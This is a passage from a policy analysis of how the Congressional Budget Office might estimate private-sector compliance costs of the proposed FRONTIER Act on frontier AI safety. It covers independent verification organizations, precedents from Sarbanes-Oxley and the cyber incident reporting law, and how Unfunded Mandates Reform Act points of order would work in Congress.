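Even the final rules might not determine what an IVO would charge. Each applicant for a license would submit its own plan, listing the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposed to use. The Under Secretary would decide whether every element of the plan was adequate. Two licensed IVOs could have very different methods and fees. An IVO could lose its license if new technology made its methods obsolete, so the work might have to change every year or two.

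The definition of a substantial modification is partly circular. It covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. But a developer can't apply the definition without already knowing which changes require an assessment. If a developer added 50 features a year and five qualified under the rules, testing those five at the $100,000 level would cost $500,000. If all 50 qualified and the developer's framework required $2 million of testing for each, the cost would be $100 million for that developer alone.

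The 180-day deadline is ambitious because the Under Secretary would have to publish each proposed rule and consider public comments before finishing it. A law on reporting cyber incidents, discussed below, took much longer to carry out. Congress passed it in March 2022, and the responsible agency proposed its rule in March 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* (2024), the final rule was then due in 2025 and likely to take effect in 2026.

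At that pace, a FRONTIER Act signed in July 2027 would lead to proposed rules in July 2029 and final ones in 2030 or later. The first IVO license could then come too late for any required IVO work to fall within CBO's five-year window. Large developers would still have to publish frameworks by July 2028, because that deadline does not depend on the rules. They would have to guess the minimum requirements and might have to redo their frameworks.

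### A standard without a price

The bill's name for the standard that an IVO would apply, under which a model's benefits must outweigh its remaining risk, is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". For a single kind of accident, it comes to:

**B > p × H**

Here *B* is the value of the model's expected benefits, *p* is the chance of the accident after safeguards, and *H* is the harm the accident would do. The highest acceptable chance of the accident is therefore *B* divided by *H*.

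Suppose a model's benefits are worth $10 billion and the accident would do $500 billion in harm. The model passes if the chance of the accident is below 2 percent. An IVO that put the chance at 1 percent would ask for nothing more. Another IVO might put it at 6 percent and tell the developer to cut the risk by more than two thirds. The same sentence of the law could therefore add nothing to the developer's costs, or it could add a year of engineering.

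No test can measure *p* directly, because the accident has never happened. The bill also does not specify whether the benefits are only what customers gain or include, for example, the value of a drug that the model might help discover in ten years. Read literally, the definition allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

To estimate the cost, CBO would need to know how risky the models are now, how much risk the law allows, and how much each step in reducing the risk to that level would cost. The FRONTIER Act's definition provides none of this information. A limit on factory emissions, by comparison, specifies how much pollution is allowed, and engineers can quote a price for a filter that meets it.

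The Under Secretary could write the standard so that analysts can estimate its cost. A rule might say, for example, that outside experts must spend 500 hours trying to get help with a biological weapon from the model, and that the developer must fix whatever problems they find. At $200 an hour, each round of testing would cost $100,000. The cost of the fixes would still be uncertain, but CBO could ask developers what similar ones had cost before. Congress could also write such a test into the bill. That would make the estimate easier, but the test might be out of date within a year and would still be required by law.

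### Estimates that come after the vote

The rules would get their own cost estimates under Title II of UMRA, which applies to federal agencies rather than Congress. Before proposing a rule that might make the private sector spend more than $100 million in a year, adjusted for inflation, an agency must assess the rule's costs and benefits. It must also consider alternatives and choose the least costly, most cost-effective or least burdensome one that achieves the rule's objectives, or explain why it did not. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *FY23 Benefit Cost Report* (2025) gives the adjusted threshold as about $200 million.

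Title II has large gaps. It exempts independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and rules that an agency issues without first publishing a proposal. It also counts only expenditures, according to the Congressional Research Service, while CBO counts lost income as well. Of 1,205 major final rules that OMB reviewed between March 1995 and September 2019, 910 contained no mandate as UMRA defines one.

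The FRONTIER Act's rules would mostly fall within Title II, because the Commerce Department is not an independent agency and would have to publish proposals. If Congress gave the same job to the SEC or a new independent commission, Title II would not apply. S. 2938 could also fall outside Title II if the Department of Energy set up its testing program through guidance and agreements instead of a rule.

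A 1993 executive order requires a regulatory impact analysis for rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, whether or not that effect is a compliance cost. The middle estimate for the FRONTIER Act, $112 million a year, would exceed that amount but is well below Title II's threshold.

The Paperwork Reduction Act also requires an estimate of burden hours. It applies when an agency collects the same information from ten or more people or firms. OMB's regulations treat any reporting requirement in a generally applicable rule as meeting that minimum, so the Act can apply even to a law that covers five developers. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal, which covered at most 15 companies, came with an hours estimate for this reason.

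These estimates should be better than CBO's, because the agency knows what its own rule requires and can revise its figures after companies comment. But they come too late to help a member decide how to vote. If the Under Secretary found in 2028 that IVO assessments would cost three times what Congress had assumed, he or she could pick a cheaper version of the rule but could not drop the assessments without a new law.

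UMRA lets a committee's chair or senior minority member ask CBO to compare its original estimate with the agency's later one. CBO must do so "to the extent practicable", and OMB must give CBO the agency's data if asked. For a law as novel as the FRONTIER Act, a committee should request this comparison as soon as the Under Secretary proposes the first rule.

### From CBO's statement to the bill for Sarbanes-Oxley

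The closest large precedent for mandatory AI audits is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, such as rules on who may approve a payment. The company's outside auditor must then report on that assessment.

CBO reviewed the Senate bill in June 2002. Its statement, included in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 107-205*, concludes that CBO could not determine whether the private-sector mandates would exceed the threshold, then $115 million. Two of its three reasons were unwritten SEC rules, including some that the bill would require and others that the SEC was about to issue under its existing powers. The latter would have made part of the baseline uncertain too. The third reason was that CBO lacked information about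 the cost of banning executives' trades at certain times.

CBO could not have given a sound dollar figure, but it could probably have told Congress that the total would exceed the $115 million threshold. The Senate committee put the number of public companies at about 16,500, so an average cost of only $7,000 a company would have reached the threshold. It is hard to imagine a yearly assessment of internal controls, with an auditor's report, costing less.

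In its discussion of regulatory costs, the committee pointed to CBO's statement, which had no figure, and to the estimates that the SEC would publish with its rules after the vote. In its 2003 rule, the SEC estimated that the managers' assessment would cost an average of $91,000 per company each year, or $1.24 billion in total, excluding auditors' fees.

Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, including about $1.3 million in auditor fees. Without those fees, the average was still more than 30 times the SEC's figure.

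That ratio exaggerates the SEC's error. The surveyed companies had average revenue of about $5 billion, while the SEC's average included thousands of small ones. Finance officers also had an interest in showing that the law was expensive. Even so, the SEC clearly underestimated the work for large companies, partly for a reason that matters for AI. The law created a board to oversee auditors, which issued its standard for these audits in 2004, after the SEC had made its estimate. Auditors facing a new standard and a new regulator tested and documented a great deal.

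In 2007 the board replaced that standard with a less demanding one. A 2009 SEC study found that companies' average cost had fallen 19 percent, from $2.87 million before the change to $2.33 million after it. Congress had not amended section 404 in the meantime.

Like those auditors, an IVO would apply a new standard under a new regulator, with its license at stake. The Sarbanes-Oxley experience is a good reason to treat the high IVO estimate of $46 million per developer as a real possibility. CBO could have used the number of firms to reach a quick answer in 2002, but it could not do so here because the plausible costs per developer fall on both sides of the $42.8 million break-even.

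### Cyber incident reports

The 2022 cyber law imposes a duty much like one in the FRONTIER Act. It requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

CBO reviewed an earlier Senate version, S. 2875, in November 2021. In its statement in *Senate Report 117-249*, CBO predicted about 500 reports a year from several hundred organizations. It expected the information to be readily available and cheap to provide, so it put the cost "well below" the thresholds, which included $170 million for the private sector. The committee seems not to have read the statement closely, because elsewhere in the same report it claimed to agree with CBO that the bill contained no mandates, although CBO had found both intergovernmental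 and private-sector mandates.

CISA expected its 2024 proposed rule to cover about 316,000 organizations and bring in about 210,000 reports over 11 years, at a cost to industry of $1.4 billion.

| | CBO on S. 2875 (2021) | CISA's proposed rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | About 500 | About 19,000, averaged over 11 years |
| Organizations | Several hundred filing reports | About 316,000 covered |
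| Cost to industry | "Well below" $170 million a year | About $127 million a year, averaged over 11 years |

The comparison is limited because S. 2875 was not the text that Congress enacted, and CISA's figures are a forecast for a proposed rule, not a record of what companies spent. The average of $127 million is also below the threshold, though no longer "well below" it. But the 11 years include some before the reporting duty was due to begin, so the cost in later years would be higher than the average and could exceed the threshold.

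Most of the difference came from scope. S. 2875 let CISA define which organizations had to report and which incidents counted. CBO had noted that broad power in the same document as a source of uncertainty about CISA's workload, but it did not treat the private-sector cost as undetermined. CBO also focused on the organizations that would file reports, while CISA counted the time that all 316,000 covered organizations would need to read the rule and work out what it required.

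An estimate for the FRONTIER Act is less prone to this error, because later rules could not extend the Act to smaller developers. An underestimate as large as 500 reports becoming 19,000 would have to come from the definition of an incident. The bill includes any "unauthorized access" to a frontier model's weights, and a strict reading might cover an employee who opened a folder containing them by mistake. If five developers each filed 200 such reports a year, and each report took 40 hours at $168 an hour, the total would be only $6.7 million.

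### How accurate official estimates have been

Wider studies do not show that governments always underestimate costs, although costs were higher than expected in these two cases. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compared forecasts for 28 rules, mainly on the environment and workplace safety, with later studies of their actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

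The forecasts of cost per unit, such as per filter or per ton of pollution removed, were more accurate. When these forecasts were wrong for ordinary environmental and safety rules, they were too low about as often as too high. Much of the error in the totals came from wrong estimates of quantities. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to install a $1 million filter, but 400 of them already have one or ignore the rule. The true cost is $600 million instead of $1 billion, even though the agency had the price of a filter right.

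OMB's 2005 review of 47 rules found a more even split. Agencies had overestimated costs for about a third of the rules and underestimated them for about a quarter. Neither study used a random sample, because researchers can check a forecast only where somebody later measured the cost.

Paperwork estimates have had less testing. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 200 of them and urged agencies to review such estimates more carefully and consult the public more. GAO looked at how agencies produced the estimates but did not time people filling in the forms, so its study cannot show whether the estimated hours are usually too high or too low.

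Harrington and colleagues called a forecast accurate if it was off by no more than 25 percent. An error of 25 percent in either direction would move the FRONTIER Act's middle estimate of $112 million to $84 million or $140 million, both below the threshold. An error like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley would be enough to push the cost over the threshold. If IVO assessments alone cost four times their middle estimate, the total would rise to about $277 million.

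### Errors when five firms hold the data

The usual causes of error would not all matter equally for frontier AI.

| Cause of error | Usual effect on the forecast | Importance for the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of firms | Either direction | Small, because the largest developers are easy to identify |
| Wrong number of tests or reports | Either direction | Large, because rules would define a substantial modification |
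| Work that firms would do anyway | Too high if analysts ignore it | Large for testing, none for the IVO contract |
| Cheaper methods | Too high | Moderate, mostly for minor updates |
| Rules that change after the forecast | Either direction | Large |
| Cautious auditors | Too low | Large for IVOs |
| Figures from interested firms | Often too high | Large |

With many firms, some errors cancel out. If an analyst's estimate for each firm is typically off by 50 percent and the errors are independent, the typical error in the total for five equal firms is about 22 percent. For 16,500 equal firms, it is less than half a percent. Errors that all the estimates share do not cancel in either case. If CBO assumed an IVO team of 15 and the rules required 40, it would underestimate the team size for all five developers.

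Cost data are harder to get for frontier testing than for most industries. An agency that wants the price of a factory filter can ask the companies that make filters. Few people outside the AI developers know how many people they assign to a release or how long the work takes, and CBO cannot compel the developers to disclose this information.

As with the baseline, developers' answers could depend on whether they supported the bill. A developer with a large testing program might give a low figure if the duties would burden a smaller rival more. CBO should ask both supporters and opponents and compare their answers.

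CBO should also ask companies for records of past work rather than predictions. A company could easily inflate a prediction that IVO assessments will cost $50 million. It would have more trouble inflating payroll records for the staff who tested its last three models, and CBO could check outside evaluators' invoices with the evaluators. The records would not show what the Under Secretary will require, but they would let CBO estimate the cost of several possible rules and tell Congress which would exceed the threshold.

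## What the estimate changes in Congress

CBO's statement can affect whether a member may raise a *point of order*, an objection that considering the bill would break the chamber's rules. The statement cannot stop the bill. UMRA is not enforced automatically, so a member has to raise the objection, and CBO plays no part in deciding it.

### Objections on the floor

Under UMRA, members of Congress can object to a bill if a committee sends it to the floor without publishing CBO's statement, whether the mandates fall on governments or on firms. They can also object to the cost itself, but only for unfunded mandates on governments. The Congressional Research Service explains that members can raise this second objection even when CBO could not make a reasonable estimate of what governments would pay.

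| Situation | Mandate on state governments | Mandate on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| The committee published no CBO statement | Members can object | Members can object |
| The cost exceeds the threshold | Members can object | No objection |
| CBO could not estimate the cost | Members can object | No objection |
| A floor amendment pushes the cost over the threshold | Members can object | No objection |

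Suppose the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the FRONTIER Act and CBO put developers' costs at $577 million a year, the high estimate above. Once the committee published CBO's estimate, nobody could use UMRA to object to the cost. The same would be true if CBO reported that it could not determine the cost.

Only the bill's preemption clause is likely to raise the question of a cost objection, because it restricts state governments. Their direct costs include revenue they could no longer raise. If three states each collected $5 million a year in fees from AI developers and had to stop, they would lose $15 million a year, or 14 percent of the $107 million threshold. They would also save whatever they now spend on enforcement.

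An objection could still be useful to opponents of preemption in the House. A member only has to identify the language that supposedly contains the mandate, and the House then votes on whether to consider the bill anyway, without the chair ruling on whether the cost exceeds the threshold. Opponents could point to section 9 of the FRONTIER Act and get a debate and a vote, even if CBO expected the states to lose almost nothing. Between 2009 and 2016, House members often raised UMRA objections to get the ten minutes of debate that came with them. If House leaders tried to waive the objection in advance, a member could object to the waiver.

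The tactic would be harder to use in the Senate, where the presiding officer can consult the Budget Committee about the cost. Senators can also vote to waive the objection. Waiving it took 60 votes from 2005 to 2007 and again from 2015 until February 2021, when Congress restored the simple majority.

Members raised 67 of these objections between 1996 and 2020, and only three succeeded, all against increases in the minimum wage. UMRA's defenders say its main effect comes earlier, while members are writing bills. In 2001 the director of the National Governors Association testified that members would ask Representative Rob Portman whether a draft might cause "an UMRA problem". The Congressional Research Service also cites documented cases in which sponsors changed a bill to keep governments' costs below the threshold.

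Enacted laws fit that account. Congress imposed 457 mandates on governments between 2006 and 2019, and 17 of them, or about 4 percent, exceeded the threshold. The share for private firms was 15 percent, even though their threshold is twice as high. The cost objection may explain part of the gap, but mandates on firms may also be more expensive, since many are taxes or insurance rules.

### Ways around the statement

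Members can object to a missing CBO statement only if a committee has reported the bill, meaning formally sent it to the full chamber. If House leaders took an AI bill straight to the floor, or a member added testing requirements to another bill by amendment, no one could object that CBO had not estimated what developers would pay.

An amendment's fate in the Senate can depend on who bears its cost. In 2005, senators defeated two minimum wage amendments to a spending bill because the amendments would have raised costs for state and local governments, which are large employers. An amendment requiring only AI companies to hire auditors would not have faced that objection, however much it cost the companies.

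Congress could also put the evaluation mandate in a spending bill, for which UMRA does not expressly require CBO to write a mandate statement. Congress has passed large mandates this way before. It raised the minimum wage in a 2007 law that funded the Iraq war, and it included requirements to offer terrorism insurance in a spending law for 2020. CBO still estimated the costs of both mandates.

The annual defense authorization bill attracts sponsors because Congress reliably passes it. CBO must review the version that each armed services committee approves, but sponsors could add an AI provision later, through a floor amendment or during the final negotiations. CBO might also decide that the national security exclusion covers the provision.

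The Corporate Transparency Act, which ordered millions of small companies to tell the Treasury who owns them, took this route. It became law in January 2021 as part of that year's defense act. A House committee had approved an earlier version in 2019, so the mandate had received some committee review. If negotiators wrote AI testing duties in the last week of negotiations, those duties could become law without any committee review.

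### Should indirect costs count?

Critics of regulation think UMRA misses much of the damage that mandates do. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform made this case in its 2018 report on the *Unfunded Mandates Information and Transparency Act of 2017*. The report quoted Government Accountability Office testimony that a rule could cut an industry's revenue by more than $100 million in a year without triggering UMRA's requirements for agencies, because the rule did not make anyone spend that much.

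AI rules could easily reduce developers' income without raising their spending. If the Under Secretary's regulations delayed one major release at each of five developers by ten days, the developers could lose $274 million in income under the earlier assumptions. The agency's UMRA analysis would not have to count that loss.

CBO already counts income that firms lose to a prohibition, so the disagreement over its own estimates is mainly about losses to people other than the regulated firm. According to the Congressional Research Service, state and local officials told the Government Accountability Office in 2005 that UMRA leaves out the profits businesses forgo and the tax revenue governments lose as a result.

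The critics' best argument is that these outside losses may be the largest. If a new model would save its customers $3 billion a year and a testing law delays it by a month, the customers lose $250 million. CBO would not count that loss, even though it exceeds the threshold.

Adding indirect costs can also exaggerate the total. If a developer spends $10 million on audits and recovers $6 million through higher prices, the audits still cost society $10 million. Adding the customers' $6 million to the developer's $10 million would count that $6 million twice. An estimate that includes the cost to a drug company of waiting for a model should also include the benefit to a power company of avoiding a cyberattack.

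Opponents of the 2017 bill were more worried about how Congress and the courts would use the figures. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote in the minority views that a new objection to private-sector mandates would make legislation harder to pass. He also thought the bill would give regulated industries an unfair advantage in weakening consumer protections.

A related argument is that showing costs without benefits makes protective laws look worse than they are. This matters most for rules against rare disasters, whose benefits may be invisible for decades. The FRONTIER Act's middle cost estimate is $112 million a year. If the disaster it is meant to prevent would do $100 billion in damage, the law breaks even if it reduces the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.112 percentage points. That reduction would prevent about one disaster every 900 years on average. In almost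 any five-year period, no disaster would happen with or without the law, so members would see only its costs.

Critics fairly reply that anyone can justify almost any rule by assuming a large enough disaster. At $1 trillion in damage, the same law would need to reduce the yearly chance of disaster by only about 1 in 9,000, and nobody can measure a change that small.

UMRA requires the committee to discuss the bill's benefits in its report. But the committee has just approved the bill, while the cost estimate comes from a nonpartisan agency, so members have good reason to trust the estimate more. A committee could make its discussion more useful by stating how much the bill would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. Members could then judge whether audits and IVOs were likely to achieve that reduction.

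### What the reform bills would change

Two bills in the 2025–2026 Congress share the name Unfunded Mandates Accountability and Transparency Act. Senator Deb Fischer introduced one of them, S. 4151, the U.S. Senate's *Unfunded Mandates Accountability and Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), on March 19, 2026. It concerns the analysis agencies do when they write rules. According to the summary on congress.wiki (2026), agencies would have to analyze a major rule's costs and benefits in detail, consult affected firms earlier, and choose the option with the greatest net benefit unless the White House office that reviews regulations approved another. People could also challenge an agency's compliance in court.

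The House bill, H.R. 580, the *Unfunded Mandates Accountability and Transparency Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), is further along. The oversight committee approved it 23 to 19 in May 2025, and it reached the House calendar on January 13, 2026, according to Legilist. It has similar provisions on agency rules and would make agencies count "reasonably foreseeable indirect costs, including revenues lost". That definition of costs would not apply to CBO's estimates.

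The requirement to maximize net benefits could make the rule under an AI law more expensive. Suppose one version of the IVO rules costs $50 million a year and prevents $80 million in expected harm, while a stricter version costs $200 million and prevents $240 million. The stricter version has the larger net benefit, $40 million against $30 million. Title II's current test favors the cheaper version, as long as it achieves the rule's objectives.

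The procedure would also take time that the FRONTIER Act does not allow. H.R. 580 would require an agency to announce a major rule at least 90 days before proposing it. The Under Secretary has 180 days to finish the FRONTIER Act's main rules. That would leave at most 90 days to publish a proposal, collect comments and issue the final version.

Early consultation has a clearer benefit, because the Under Secretary would need the developers' cost figures before settling on a rule. But those few companies would then help shape the rule before most other people had seen it, which is the advantage Cummings objected to.

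Section 9 of H.R. 580 would let members of Congress object to a bill because its private-sector mandates exceeded the threshold, as they now can for mandates on governments. Members could object to the FRONTIER Act at the high estimate, but not at the middle estimate of $112 million. The 2017 bill had a similar provision, with an exception for mandates that Congress paid for. Under that exception, taxpayers would pay for AI audits of some of the world's richest companies. The congress.wiki summary of S. 4151 mentions no such objection.

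Under Section 9, a bill whose private-sector cost CBO could not determine would still face no objection, because the section amends only the rule about exceeding the threshold. Since 2006, CBO has been unable to determine private-sector costs almost as often as it has found them to be above the threshold.

Sponsors would then have a reason to leave the choice of test to the Under Secretary. If an AI bill specified an expensive test, CBO could estimate its cost and opponents could object, but without a specified test CBO might be unable to estimate the cost, and opponents could not raise that objection. To make a cost limit work for AI bills, members would have to apply it to undetermined costs too, but that could allow objections to almost any bill that leaves technical details to an agency.

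The 2017 bill, a version of which passed the House in 2018, also had a useful provision that H.R. 580 lacks. It would have let a committee's chair or senior minority member require an agency to study what an existing rule had actually cost and achieved. Three years after the first IVO assessments, Congress could have used such a study to find out whether an IVO contract cost $2 million or $35 million. Cummings objected that these studies would take staff away from agencies' main work. For a new kind of mandate that affects five companies, one study would be worth the staff time because it would provide the first reliable data.

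A different proposal, H.R. 2524, would let congressional committees use accounting firms to estimate costs. A firm would know from experience how many hours its own staff spend on an audit, which CBO does not. But accounting firms are also obvious candidates to audit AI developers, so a firm that estimated the cost of the FRONTIER Act's audits might later sell them. At the middle fee of $1 million, auditing five developers would bring in $5 million a year, and IVO contracts would be worth far more to any firm that could get a license.

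The conflict of interest could push an estimate in either direction. A low figure would help the bill pass and create the market for evaluations, while a high one would prepare clients for high fees. A firm that already audited a developer's accounts might also hesitate to publish an estimate the developer disliked.

The congressional text of the FRONTIER Act would not solve this problem, because its ban on financial interests between a compliance auditor and a developer does not mention work for Congress. Committees could require firms to disclose their AI clients and bar them for several years from selling audits whose cost they had estimated.

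Like the AI bills, all of these proposals will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

### Cost in the 2026 debate

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have made arguments about cost without estimating the cost of compliance. Representative Jay Obernolte says that Congress must keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation", according to his office. The sponsors' warning about a patchwork of state rules is also an argument about cost. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives dollar amounts for the bill's tiers and penalties but doesn't estimate what developers would spend to comply.

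Some of the bill's critics are concerned about its effect on state laws rather than its cost. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June discussion draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judges it harmful on balance because it would preempt so many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes much the same complaint about the FRONTIER Act.

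An estimate under UMRA would reflect little of this objection. CBO would report little or no cost to a state that stopped enforcing an AI safety law, even if its residents were less safe as a result. Supporters could cite that finding even though the debate was about protecting residents.

Opponents have no official figure to cite when they attack the compliance burden, because no committee has approved the bill and CBO has issued no estimate. Earlier disputes produced numbers such as the 5,000 hours in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal and Rinehart's totals for California's privacy rules, but neither includes anything like an IVO.

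A CBO statement might not settle the argument. If CBO reported that it could not determine the cost, supporters could correctly say that it had not found costs above the threshold, and opponents could correctly say that it had not ruled them out. The House could still vote on the bill the same day.
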